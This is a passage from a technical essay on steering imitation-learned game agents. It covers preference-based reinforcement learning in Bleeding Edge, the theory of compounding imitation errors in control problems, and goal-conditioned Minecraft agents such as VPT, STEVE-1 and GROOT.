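A reward model could easily make this mistake when the end of a run can almost be predicted from its start. But this explanation is a guess, and it doesn't quite fit the 20% figure, because a model that scored shorter runs higher should get most of the same-group pairs right and so land well above 20%. The reward model built on the agent's own transformer didn't have this problem and reached about 90% for the right jumppad too.

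### Why the agent still needed a day of play

For the last stage, the agent played, the reward model gave each finished run a score r between 0 and 1, and an algorithm called REINFORCE adjusted the policy:

change in parameters ∝ r(run) · Σ ∇ log π(action taken | recent pictures)

The sum covers every step of the run, so each action in a high-scoring run becomes more probable, whether or not it affected the score. The researchers updated the policy 600 times, once after every 16 runs, for a total of 9,600 runs. At up to ten seconds each, that is at most about 27 hours of play. They changed only the small network after the transformer, and found they didn't need a penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

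This worked with all the reward models when the target was the left jumppad, and more accurate reward models generally gave better results. The agents needed most of the 600 updates.

Under the Bayesian calculation in the first section, this should have been quick. A mode that starts with a probability of one third reaches 93% after three examples, if each is three times as likely under it as under the alternatives. The agent already went left in more than 30% of runs, and the reward model already captured the researchers' preference. Training was slow because the algorithm had to turn that preference into joystick movements. Each run produced one score for up to 100 steps with 16 choices at each, so the algorithm could identify the choices that mattered only by averaging over many runs.

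To speed this up, Jelley and colleagues added a stage they call preference fine-tuning. They scored the runs already used to train the reward model, kept the top 20% and trained the agent to imitate those. This needs no new play, and it gives the agent much more information per run, because imitation supplies a target for every choice at every step instead of one score at the end. The top 20% is 200 examples from 1,000 runs, but only three from the 15 runs behind about 100 comparisons.

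Preference fine-tuning improved the results of online training for every reward model. But fine-tuning alone only partly aligned the agent, even with the reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons. Online training then raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

This partial result may be the most useful one for comparing games with text. The examples showed exactly the wanted behavior, and the agent was capable of it, since it had produced them itself. One might expect a couple of hundred such examples to make a language model reliably choose one of three familiar behaviors. Here they moved the agent toward the wanted behavior, but online training was still needed. Part of the reason may be that the researchers again changed only the last layers. They also didn't try direct preference optimization, which they mention as a possible way to avoid online training, so the experiment doesn't show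 that online training was necessary.

The 100 comparisons would have taken a person less than an hour, but the play took about a day per agent on a machine with two graphics processors. The task lasted only ten seconds, and a preference about how an agent plays a whole match would need far longer runs, each still ending in a single score.

More demonstrations can make later reinforcement learning more efficient, at least in theory. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyze agents that first clone experts and then learn online from preferences. They prove limits on regret, the reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy, and these limits shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. In simulated control tasks, these agents had lower regret than agents that used only cloning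 or only online preference learning. *Generating environments and pre-training agents for efficient reinforcement learning*, an Edinburgh thesis, also presents imitation as a way to make reinforcement learning more efficient. This claim is more modest than the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the agent still has to learn by acting.

### Why right was harder than left

The left and right jumppads seem equally hard to reach. But without preference fine-tuning, the agents trained to go right succeeded in only about 40% of runs after the full day of play.

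The researchers found that the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the left jumppad started fairly evenly from all four spawn points, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right jumppad started from the two right-hand spawn points. An agent that always reached the right jumppad from the left-hand spawn points and never from the others would succeed half the time, so a 40% success rate is close to what one would expect if training had worked for the left-hand spawn points and had little effect for the right-hand ones.

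The even split among jumppads had hidden how heavily the fine-tuned agent's exit depended on its starting position. Of the successful right-going runs, 84% came from the bottom-left spawn, so most runs from that spawn must have gone right. A player drawn from the mixture who favored the right jumppad would instead go there from any starting position.

The agent may have learned separate habits for different views rather than a single "go right" trait. For example, it may have turned the joystick one way on seeing the island from the bottom left and another way on seeing it from the other side. This is plausible because the agent's three-second memory was too short to hold a lasting intention. If so, rewarding the habit at one spawn point would do little at the others, just as truthfulness about one operator generalized little to the rest in Joshi and colleagues' second set of networks.

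The competing explanation is that the agent explored too little. It may have had a shared tendency to go right, but followed that tendency so rarely from the right-hand spawns that training had almost nothing to reinforce. The numbers make this plausible too. If about 30% of its runs ended at the right jumppad and 1% of those began on the right-hand side, that is 3 runs in every 1,000. Over 9,600 runs, that would give about 29 examples, or one every 20 updates.

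The scoring rule may have made the problem worse. A run to the wrong jumppad ranked above a run that reached none, so it could earn a middling score, and REINFORCE makes any action with a positive score more probable. Training favors better runs on average, but only if the agent tries them. The agent may have spent much of the day practicing the wrong exits from the right-hand spawns.

#### Evidence for each reading

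Jelley and colleagues favored the second explanation and tested it by applying online training to the base policy, which had not been fine-tuned and whose successful routes were more varied. As they expected, training was more even between left and right, though left kept a slight advantage. It was also slower and ended at a lower success rate. So fine-tuning on 300 clean trajectories made the agent more competent but removed some of the variety that later training needed. In a workshop version of the paper, they add that the agent's behavior became less diverse at every stage, which generally made learning more efficient but could make the policy more brittle.

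The result doesn't rule out separate habits, though. An agent with a separate habit for each spawn point would also learn more evenly if it tried the right jumppad from all of them.

Preference fine-tuning provides better evidence against the first reading, at least in its strict form. It used the fine-tuned agent's own runs, so almost none of its right-going examples can have started on the right-hand side. If the proportions above hold, there were about 3 in the full set of 1,000 runs, before the researchers discarded the lower-scoring 80%. Yet after this stage, online training made the agent go right in nearly every run, on the same budget that had previously left it near 40%. Examples from one side of the island must have helped the agent go right from the other side, or at least removed whatever was preventing it. The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two readings, in which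 the spawn points shared some tendency to go right, but too weakly for rewards on one side to make the agent reliably go right from the other within 600 updates.

A cleaner test would reward the agent only for runs from the left-hand spawns and measure how often it goes right from the right-hand ones. If that rate rises along with the rate from the left-hand spawns, the agent has something like a trait; otherwise, it has habits. Breaking down the preference fine-tuning results by spawn point would give a rougher answer without new training.

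To find out how much exploration matters, one could widen the agent's choices before online training begins. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, propose a way to do this. Suppose a demonstrator has been in situation s a total of T(s) times and took action a in T(s, a) of them. In the simplest case, ordinary cloning gives that action a probability of

T(s, a) / T(s)

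which is zero if the demonstrator never took it. Their method estimates what the demonstrator might do, allowing for the small sample:

(T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A)

where A is the number of possible actions. With two actions and 20 demonstrations that all go left, cloning would never go right, whereas this estimate gives right a probability of 1 in 22, or 4.5%. With 2,000 such demonstrations, the probability drops to 0.05%. The policy therefore becomes more varied only where the data are thin.

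Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that an ordinary cloned policy can lack an action it needs, and that it will then never discover that action through its own play. Adding random actions everywhere also fixes this, but the amount must be tiny to preserve what the policy already does well, so finding the missing action can take a very long time. On three simulated robot tasks, their method's success rate after 1,000 practice runs was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than that of ordinary cloning.

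The Bleeding Edge agent had little data of this kind: 300 trajectories across four spawn points and three jumppads is only 25 per combination, even if evenly spread. If widening the agent's choices fixed the problem with the right jumppad without any preference fine-tuning, that would confirm exploration was the bottleneck. It would not show that the agent had a general trait, for the same reason that the base policy's results don't.

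The agent trained from scratch on the 300 trajectories had a much narrower spread over the jumppads than the pretrained one. After online training, the pretrained agent was much better at going left but worse at going right. These results varied a lot between training runs, so they are suggestive at most, but they fit the idea that an agent needs to produce the wanted behavior from each starting point, and that general variety is a poor substitute.

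### How far a jumppad stands in for a persona

The preferences in the experiment came from a rule that was always accurate and consistent. Human judges would add noise, especially when judging a quality such as fair play or aggression, so they would probably need more than 100 comparisons. The task was also short enough for a judge to see everything relevant in a single view of the run, without having to decide which part of a long match made it better.

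However, training only the last layers may have made the agent slower to change and less able to carry a preference from one spawn point to another. These layers received the transformer's internal description of the pictures. If that description didn't represent "heading for the right jumppad" similarly from both sides of the island, the last layers would have had to learn each case separately. Training the whole network might have fixed this, at some risk to the general skills from pretraining.

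A jumppad is only a location, and the researchers did not test whether training an agent to go left also changed the rest of how it played. An agent that always takes the left exit may fight exactly as before. The experiment therefore shows that developers can select a mode in one situation, though even there the selection may not carry over from one starting point to another. It does not show whether the agent had learned anything as broad as how to play like a cautious player or a good teammate.

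A cloned agent may not preserve the differences between the people it learned from. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024) compares human players of Bleeding Edge with a GPT-based agent trained to play it, along three dimensions of behavior. People differed substantially on all three, but the agent's behavior did not show the same variation. If cloned agents in this game tend to lose the differences between players, tuning has fewer styles of play to select from.

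The more recent *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) took a different approach to style. Its agents learned combat styles for parts of the console game Horizon Forbidden West in training scenarios that rewarded each style, against 19 different enemy machines in three locations. The developers have to design the rewards and build the scenarios, and the agent has to play through them, but the developers don't have to assume that a style rewarded in one scenario will appear in the others.

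## A control problem in which small imitation errors grow

Compounding error may explain some of the Bleeding Edge agent's failures, but those runs involve too many other causes to measure its effect. It is easier to isolate in simple control problems. In some of them, one can calculate how an imitator's small mistakes grow into large ones and which changes to the agent or its data would prevent this.

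### One mistake, many lost steps

Suppose an imitator copies an expert over a run of T steps. In the situations the expert visits, it picks a wrong action with probability e at each step, and every step spent off the expert's path costs 1. If the imitator always returns to the path immediately, its expected cost is eT. If it never returns, a mistake at the first step costs T, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on, for a total of at most

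eT + e(T − 1) + … + e = eT(T + 1)/2

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected cost is 0.1 in the first case and about 5 in the second. An imitator may well never return to the path, because the expert never left it and the recordings therefore contain no examples of getting back. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the cost of behavior cloning can grow as eT² for this reason. Foster and colleagues explain that this can happen in a problem with only three states.

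For years, this looked like the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster and colleagues showed that it depends partly on the training loss. Ross and Bagnell's analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time. The log loss that language models use adds up over the whole trajectory, so minimizing it makes the complete recorded trajectories as probable as possible. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

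reward lost compared with the expert ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the most reward a run can earn, N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded trajectories. The length of the run, T, does not appear.

The proof uses the first disagreement between the imitator and the expert. Until the imitator picks an action that the expert would not have picked, both are in the same situation. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same on the expert's runs as on the imitator's, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. After a disagreement, the imitator can lose at most R. Even if every run with a disagreement loses the full R, the bound does not depend on T.

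This guarantee requires that the candidate policies include the expert and that the same policy be used at every step, as in a transformer. If each step can earn a reward of 1, then R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. The guarantee is weaker when the expert's choices are partly random, because the loss then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, and the number of trajectories needed can again grow with T². Neither human players nor people who write text are deterministic, so this last condition doesn't distinguish imitating gameplay from imitating text.

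### Close is not equal

The argument about the first disagreement requires an imitator that matches the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is feasible with tokens or buttons. But if the expert tilts a joystick to 0.437 and the imitator tilts it to 0.436, they have already disagreed, and under the bound the whole run counts as lost.

More data does not fix this. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a simple curve from n perfect samples. The learner's average error can fall to about 1/n, but its prediction at a new point is almost never exactly right.

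One can measure the distance between the two actions instead, but then the result depends on what happens to small distances over time. In the simplest model, the agent makes a new mistake of size d at every step, and its existing distance from the expert's path is multiplied by a factor a:

error(t+1) = a · error(t) + d

Starting from zero, the error after 100 steps is d · (a¹⁰⁰ − 1)/(a − 1). If a = 0.9, the error stays below 10d. If a = 1, it reaches 100d, and if a = 1.1, it reaches about 138,000d. If d is a tenth of a millimeter, these errors are about one millimeter, one centimeter and almost 14 meters. Better imitation helps little in the last case, because halving d delays the same error by only about seven steps.

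The value of a depends both on the game, such as whether a marble is rolling in a bowl or balancing on top of one, and on how the agent reacts to its own errors. If a driver drifts to the right, steering gently left shrinks the error, but overcorrecting makes it grow.

### Two systems that look the same

Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a problem in which deviations die out if the expert acts or if nobody acts, but grow if a typical imitator acts.

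The core of the problem has two candidate systems, each with a state made up of two numbers, x and y. For one choice of the researchers' parameter, the systems evolve as follows when nobody acts:

System 1: next x = 1.2x + 0.3y, next y = −0.3x + 0.6y

System 2: next x = −0.95x + 0.3y, next y = 0.6y

Both settle to zero. In system 1, x would grow by itself, but a positive x pushes y below zero, and y then pulls x back.

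An agent acts by adding amounts to the next values of x and y. Each system has its own expert, which brings x to zero in one step. The expert for system 1 adds −1.2x − 0.3y to the next x and 0.3x to the next y. The expert for system 2 adds 0.95x − 0.3y to the next x.

All the demonstrations in this part of the problem have x = 0. At x = 0, both experts add −0.3y and both systems respond identically, so the demonstrations contain no information about which system the learner is in.

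If a small error makes x nonzero, the experts' corrections have opposite signs, and each one makes x 2.15 times as large at every step in the other's system. A compromise slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If the imitator adds kx, it multiplies x by 1.2 + k in system 1 and by −0.95 + k in system 2. The best compromise, k = −0.125, still enlarges x by 7.5% per step in both systems. After 100 steps, the error is nearly 1,400 times its original size.

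Both systems settle without help, so doing nothing would be safe. But the imitator has to copy what the experts do when x = 0, which is to add −0.3y. This cancels the pull of y on x that kept system 1 stable. Copying the expert correctly therefore removes this source of stability, and the recordings don't show what the expert uses in its place.

In the full construction, the first error arises because half of the runs begin in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve that the imitator can only approximate. The expert moves from there to exactly x = 0, but the imitator lands slightly to one side.

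### How general the problem is

For any learner of a certain broad type, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some version of this problem gives

extra cost when acting ≥ C · min{ 1.05ᵀ · ε, 1/(ML²) }

Up to a constant, ε is the error a learner can achieve in the expert's situations. L and M limit how steep and how curved the learned policy can be, and C is a constant that does not depend on T. The cost therefore grows exponentially until it reaches a ceiling. More demonstrations reduce ε, but slowly. If ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, collecting four times as many halves it, but 14 more steps of 5% growth about double the cost and cancel the improvement.

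The bound applies to policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state and, if they are random, add the same kind of noise in every state. It also assumes that the learner isn't given the system's dynamics and can't practice in the system. Under these conditions, the bound holds for any training algorithm. Reinforcement learning on the recordings also fails, even if the learner is given the exact cost function to minimize.

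If the system is unstable when nobody acts, the growth factor in the bound rises from 1.05 to 2, and the bound no longer requires restrictions on the policy. No method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential error growth in all such problems, provided the state has enough dimensions.

For stable systems, each restriction on the policy suggests a way to avoid the growing errors, which is to lift that restriction. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem in which the system multiplies x by, say, either 1.1 or −1.1, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent with memory can observe one step, work out the sign and cancel x from then on.

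An agent without memory can guess the sign at random each time. A correct guess eliminates the error, and a wrong one makes it 2.2 times as large. Five wrong guesses in a row, which have a 1 in 32 chance, increase an error of 0.01 to about 0.5. Random guessing therefore causes rare large failures instead of a steady drift in every run.

A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually refining random noise, can represent this choice between opposite corrections. Robotics researchers usually justify such policies by noting that demonstrators act in several modes, but in this problem the policies help even though the expert has only one mode.

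The researchers also simulated their stable system. Ordinary cloning drifted badly, and its errors when controlling the system grew during training even as its errors on held-out demonstrations shrank. Diffusion policies did better, and improved further when they carried out actions in chunks of four or eight. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy. They caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, because random actions don't respond to the state and so leave the system's natural damping intact.

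The last remedy is to change the data. If the expert's demonstrations spread smoothly over the region around the path, even plain cloning avoids exponential growth in the error, including in systems that are unstable when no control is applied. With a few demonstrations in which x was slightly off zero, the learner could have told which system it was in.

The theorem for stable systems does not directly cover the Bleeding Edge agent, which has three seconds of memory and can randomize differently in different situations. These features make it possible to keep small errors from growing, but behavior cloning doesn't necessarily produce an agent that uses them this way. The training loss doesn't specifically reward an agent for testing how the game responds.

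### Acting without looking

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) investigated why action chunking works. An agent that uses action chunking looks at the state, commits to its next several actions, and looks again only after completing them.

Suppose the environment alone shrinks a deviation by 10% per step, and each faulty reaction by the agent multiplies it by 1.5. If the agent reacts at every step, the deviation grows by 35% per step. If it reacts only once every eight steps, the deviation shrinks to about 65% of its original size over those eight steps (1.5 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.65). The agent is no better at correcting errors, but the deviation has more time to shrink between faulty reactions.

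Zhang and colleagues prove that in stable systems, sufficiently long chunks of actions keep the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. These chunks can still be quite short, but the agent has to carry out each one in full without adjusting to new observations. An agent that predicts eight actions and then revises the plan after the first doesn't get this guarantee.

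One test of action chunking used a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool, with each policy trained on 100 expert trajectories. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions without correction greatly increased the success rate. The arm's low-level controller helped by steering it toward the position the policy outputs, which makes the system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance. If an environment enlarges deviations by 10% per step, they more than double over eight steps without a correction.

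For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the expert slightly off the path, so the recordings show how the expert returns. In their analysis, a mixture of clean and noisy runs is enough to prevent errors from growing exponentially, as long as the system and policies are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances. In the simulations, this approach worked about as well as methods in which the expert repeatedly provides corrections.

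When the researchers trained the HalfCheetah agent to imitate the noisy actions instead of the intended ones, its performance collapsed at a noise level that had helped when the labels were the intended actions.

Ordinary play data lie in between. People often slip and recover, so a year of recordings covers many situations off the ideal route. This may be why the pretrained Bleeding Edge agent could recover after hitting a wall. But training on these recordings also treats each slip as an action to imitate, much like training on the noisy labels. Recordings of skilled players contain fewer slips to copy but also fewer recoveries to learn from.

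### How continuous a game really is

Many game agents choose from a finite set of actions rather than a continuous range. The Bleeding Edge agent, for example, picks one of 11 values for each joystick axis. If an axis runs from −1 to 1 and the values are evenly spaced, rounding changes the recorded stick position by at most 0.1. The agent can match the rounded recording exactly, so the kind of guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved applies again, at least for the rounded actions.

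However, the character's position and speed remain continuous, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the effects of rounding can grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that if the dynamics are stable and the probabilities of the rounded actions change smoothly from one state to the next, the combined damage from rounding and limited data grows at most with T². The paper also finds simple bins preferable to learned ways of grouping actions, especially when the expert is deterministic. So a gamepad agent can avoid exponential growth, but only under assumptions about the game's physics that a language model doesn't need when it writes an answer.

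*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measurement of how quickly small errors grow in commercial games. The agent needs the game to pause while it chooses its next actions, so the researchers tested whether pausing altered the physics. They recorded people playing several games for five minutes each, in sections without random enemy behavior. Then they replayed the same inputs from the same starting positions, both in real time and with frequent pauses. The replays visibly diverged from the original after about one minute in games with continuous actions, and after about three minutes in games with only discrete actions. Pausing made no difference, and the researchers attributed the divergence to accumulated error.

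Continuous inputs led to faster divergence, which fits the theory, but discrete inputs only delayed divergence. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different games, which may differ in other ways. The timing also doesn't show whether the gap grew exponentially or at a steady rate. No agent was reacting to the screen, so the test measures how sensitive the games are, not how an imitator behaves in a closed loop. A competent player would have corrected most of these small differences, while a poor imitator might have made them larger.

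Continuous control does not always lead to the worst case, either. In one experiment, Foster and colleagues cloned an expert controlling a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions. The imitator lost no greater a share of the total available reward in long runs than in short ones. The exponential bound describes the hardest problems of its kind, and an actual game may be much easier.

#### Mistakes in text

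In simplified text-generation experiments, Foster and colleagues found that an imitator's performance depended little on text length, though the results were less clear than in the control tasks.

A language-model agent that edits files or operates a website is in a closed loop too. If it deletes the wrong file at step 5, it still has to work without that file at step 50. With an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. If that chance were 0.1%, it would complete the task 90% of the time.

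Real agents can do better than this calculation suggests, because many mistakes are reversible and error messages often reveal them. They can also do worse, because their earlier mistakes stay in context. If a model infers from the text what sort of writer it is imitating, a transcript full of mistakes is evidence of a careless writer, which makes further mistakes more likely even though the task is no harder.

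Language-model agents therefore face the problem that Ross and Bagnell described, in which one wrong action can spoil the rest of a run. Game agents can face this problem too, and they are more exposed than language-model agents to the continuous version, in which a small error in each action pushes the agent a little further off course.

### What recorded preferences leave out

In the stable problem that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, every expert run has a cost of zero, so someone comparing two of the recordings would have no reason to prefer either. Even a perfect reward model would not help a learner that has only those recordings, because the bound holds for learners that already know the cost. The learner lacks information about how the system responds, and judgments about which outcome is better don't provide it.

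Real recordings vary in quality, so preferences among them are informative, but only about what the recordings contain. Direct preference optimization, for example, computes its loss from the probabilities of the recorded actions in the recorded situations. Two policies that agree in all those situations have the same loss, even if one recovers from hitting a wall and the other keeps running into it. Any difference between them in other situations depends on how the network generalizes. This matters more after tuning, because tuning is meant to change what the agent does, and an agent that behaves differently reaches different situations.

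Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, a doctoral thesis, makes the general case for interaction. Nobody can tell whether a policy recovers from its mistakes by evaluating it only in recorded situations. Swamy compares three kinds of imitation, where ε is the average error per step in matching the expert, by whichever measure each method uses:

| What the learner can use | Largest possible gap to the expert, up to a constant |
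|---|---|
| Recordings only | εT² |
| Recordings and its own runs | εT |
| Its own runs, and an expert who gives the right action in each situation it reaches | εhT |

Here h measures recoverability, roughly the number of steps the expert would need to make up for any single wrong action. If h is small, asking an expert is about as good as comparing one's own runs with the recordings. If recovery is impossible, h can be as large as T, and asking an expert loses its advantage over using recordings alone. In Swamy's example, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff. Practice reveals that it sometimes falls, but it cannot climb back up, so it has to make fewer mistakes.

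Swamy's conclusion and that of Foster and colleagues seem to conflict because their analyses hold different things fixed. Swamy starts from a given error per step and asks how much reward the learner can lose as a result. Foster and colleagues start from a given number of demonstrations and assume that the learner could represent the expert exactly. They prove that, under their conditions, interaction offers no general advantage over training on recordings with the log loss. Exact representation is a doubtful assumption for an agent that sees a shrunken image and remembers three seconds of a match. Zhang and colleagues also show that disturbing the demonstrators and recording their corrections can supply the missing information without interaction. Developers who have only a large archive of play data can't do this.

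#### When judging is easier than acting

Interaction can also improve preference tuning in text. Swamy compared two methods of tuning a model to summarize posts, using the same starting model and the same preferences. One applied direct preference optimization to the fixed data. The other trained a reward model, then had the language model practice by writing summaries for the reward model to score. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, consistently favored the second method. When the summaries were only two words long, though, practice improved the win rate by about 1% at most.

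Compounding error might explain this pattern, since errors have little chance to build up in a two-word summary. Swamy favors a different explanation, that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and practice then uses computation to find a policy that the reward model scores highly. Two words are about as easy to write as to judge, so practice adds little. In another test, the score depended on similarity to a reference summary that the model couldn't see, which made the summary hard to judge. Practice didn't improve results in that test either.

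In Swamy's maze example, a reward only has to specify where the exit is, but an agent has to choose the right turn at every junction. The Bleeding Edge results fit this example, since the reward model needed far less data to recognize the left exit than the agent needed to learn the way there. Both explanations may apply to games, and either one is a reason to let the agent act and then judge what it does.

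Learning by acting can take many practice runs if the agent has to find good behavior by chance. A run of T choices between two options has 2ᵀ possible outcomes. Swamy's thesis includes methods that start some practice runs from situations in the expert's demonstrations, so the agent only has to explore nearby. Developers could try this with the right-hand spawn points in Bleeding Edge, from which the agent almost never reached the right jumppad. If the game can load positions from partway along a human player's route, the agent could practice the end of the crossing before it has learned the beginning.

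## Minecraft: giving a game policy something to be prompted with

Practice can change what a cloned agent does, and so can changing its input. A language model has a prompt, but the Bleeding Edge agent had only the last three seconds of the screen. In Minecraft, an open-ended game of gathering, building and fighting in a world of blocks, researchers started with a similar policy and added an input for goals. Their agents still use the mouse and keyboard, so the results help show whether game agents are hard to steer because their actions are too low-level or because they lack a conditioning input.

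### Seventy thousand hours and no way to ask

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) cloned the base policy from about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos that people had posted online. These videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play while a program logged their inputs. They then trained a second network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, which is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. After training on 1,962 hours of logged play, this network got 90.6% of keypresses right, and the researchers used it to label the online videos.

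The resulting policy, VPT, acted 20 times a second. It chopped trees, swam, hunted animals and looted villages. In an hour it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches that most tools require, while the contractors made 5.44. Its only input was its past observations, so, as Baker and colleagues put it, "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks".

Further training could shift the policy's behavior. Training it to imitate videos of people starting a new game, a subset of the original data, made crafting tables 2.5 times as common and produced no new behaviors. Training it to imitate contractors who had ten minutes to build a house made crafting tables 213 times as common, and the policy also began to make wooden and stone tools. The first result looks like selection, but the second is harder to classify. Pretraining clearly contributed to the second, because the policy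 did better after this tuning the longer it had been pretrained, even when its untuned play had stopped improving.

Reinforcement learning took the agent further but required far more play. Over about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or more than 25 years of game time, the agent earned rewards for the items that lead up to a diamond pickaxe. By the end, it made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. When trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the agent never got beyond the four items it could already make. The researchers suspect that training on the early steps destroyed the skills needed for later ones before the agent could use them. Tuning a policy's weights can therefore remove behaviors that would have been worth selecting.

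#### Conditioning on what players say

Baker and colleagues also tried to make prompts from players' commentary. Many players talk while they record, and about 17,000 hours of the videos had captions. The researchers cut these videos into 30-second pieces, turned the words around each piece into a vector, and continued cloning with that vector as an extra input. They could then give the policy a sentence such as "I'm going to collect seeds".

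The sentences steered the agent a little. Across 1,000 five-minute episodes per sentence, the agent collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them, and traveled farther when it mentioned exploring. But the researchers couldn't get it to pick flowers or hunt, and they saw no sign that "I'm going to make a house" led to more building. When the sentence specified a wooden pickaxe but the agent had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. The researchers judged the steering "too weak to be practically useful".

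A possible reason is that cloning teaches a policy to use an input only if the input helps predict actions that the screen leaves uncertain. Players who can make a stone pickaxe usually do, so a caption adds little to what the inventory already shows. Commentary also strays from the game, and a joke about the weather doesn't help predict the next mouse movement.

### Labeling play with what it led to

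A recording does contain better evidence about goals, because it shows what happened next. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) used this evidence to give VPT a goal input, through a method called hindsight relabeling. The method treats whatever the player ended up doing as if it had been the goal. For example, a recording of a player who wanders into a lake by accident can still serve as a demonstration of how to get into a lake.

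The researchers picked a random later moment in a recording and took the 16 frames leading up to it, which last less than a second. MineCLIP, a network that gives similar vectors to Minecraft clips and the words that go with them, turned those frames into a goal vector z. They attached z to every step that led there, then picked another moment further on and repeated the process. They fine-tuned VPT on the result with the usual cloning loss and one more input:

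loss = − Σ log π(action taken | what the player had observed so far, z)

The fine-tuning used 54 million frames, about a month of play, from contractors and from VPT itself. Only the translation of text into goal vectors needed labels. For that, Lifshitz and colleagues matched 2,000 clips, less than half an hour of play in total, with instructions by hand. They then enlarged this set automatically and trained a small separate network on it. The computation cost $60, and the fine-tuning used about 1% as much compute as pretraining.

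The policy still tended to ignore its goal. To fix this, the researchers borrowed classifier-free guidance from image generators. They left out the goal in a tenth of the training data, so that the same network could also act without one. At each step of play, they computed the scores (logits) for every action both ways and combined them:

score = (1 + λ) · score with the goal − λ · score without it

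In terms of probabilities, the agent then chooses an action a in proportion to

p(a) · [p(a | z) / p(a)]^(1 + λ)

The ratio in brackets measures how strongly the action is evidence for the goal, as in Bayes' rule, and guidance counts this evidence 1 + λ times. Suppose the agent must either attack a block or move on, and the goal raises the probability of attacking from 10% to 20%. With λ = 5, guidance raises that probability to about 94%.

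With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood, without any change to its weights. The goal had influenced the agent's choices even without guidance, but only slightly at each step, as one would expect of controller-level actions.

With a suitable text prompt, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT with no prompt. Compared with the version of VPT that used captions, it collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood, in half the time. Lifshitz and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the relabeled data. It collected dirt fairly well but couldn't find and chop down trees. Much of the skill must therefore have come from VPT's pretraining.

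Linking goals to skills still took a fair amount of data. Wood and dirt collection stayed roughly flat until the policy had trained on 60 million frames, slightly more than one pass through the month of play. That is much less than 70,000 hours of play, though still well over a thousand examples.

The finished agent was also sensitive to how it was prompted. It collected about 9 blocks of dirt when prompted with "get dirt" and 27 when the prompt repeated the request in five different ways. It almost never succeeded when asked directly to build a tower, but it succeeded half the time when the researchers first prompted it to gather dirt and then to build.

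### Goals taken from a video

The last second of a recording shows an outcome but not how the player got there, so *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a longer reference video as the prompt. In its example, a player with an axe stands in front of a tree. Some players chop the tree and others walk past it. Predicting the next frames requires knowing how the game works and which of the two this player intends, so a network that has to predict them should learn to represent the intention.

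During training, an encoder turns a complete recording into a goal vector g, and a policy learns to reproduce the player's actions given g. The loss has two parts:

loss = − λ₁ Σ log π(action taken | observations so far, g) + λ₂ · KL( q(g | whole recording) ‖ p(g | recording so far) )

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, q is the encoder, and p is a second encoder that predicts the goal from the past alone. The cloning term rewards any g that helps predict actions. By itself, it would let the encoder store incidental details of the future, such as where the next tree stands. The KL term penalizes information in g that can't be predicted from the past, so mainly the useful information remains. Agents trained with this term collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as agents trained without it.

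GROOT's g is a learned version of the hidden variable in the mixture formula, and a developer can set it directly.

Cai and colleagues trained GROOT from scratch, without any text, and had ten players compare videos of different agents on 30 tasks. GROOT rated 150 points above the next-best agent, which corresponds to winning 70% of comparisons, but far below people. Its advantage was largest on tasks where the procedure matters, such as building. Prompted with one clip of digging down and another of tunneling sideways, GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts, while STEVE-1 found none.

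A video can be ambiguous, however. Clips of chopping trees and of harvesting crops partly overlapped in GROOT's goal space, presumably because both mostly show repeated attacks. Results also depended heavily on which reference video the researchers chose. *GROOT-2* (2024) attributes this ambiguity to the lack of human guidance when a network learns goals from recordings without text, and adds a limited amount of labeled data to reduce the ambiguity. Cai and colleagues suggested using human preferences to align the goal space with what people mean.

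### Tuning the goal and freezing the player

Preferences can also improve one goal vector at a time. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) do this in *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference*, which they later expanded and published at a 2026 machine learning conference as *Preference Goal Tuning*. They freeze all of the policy's weights and train only the goal vector, which has 512 numbers in GROOT.

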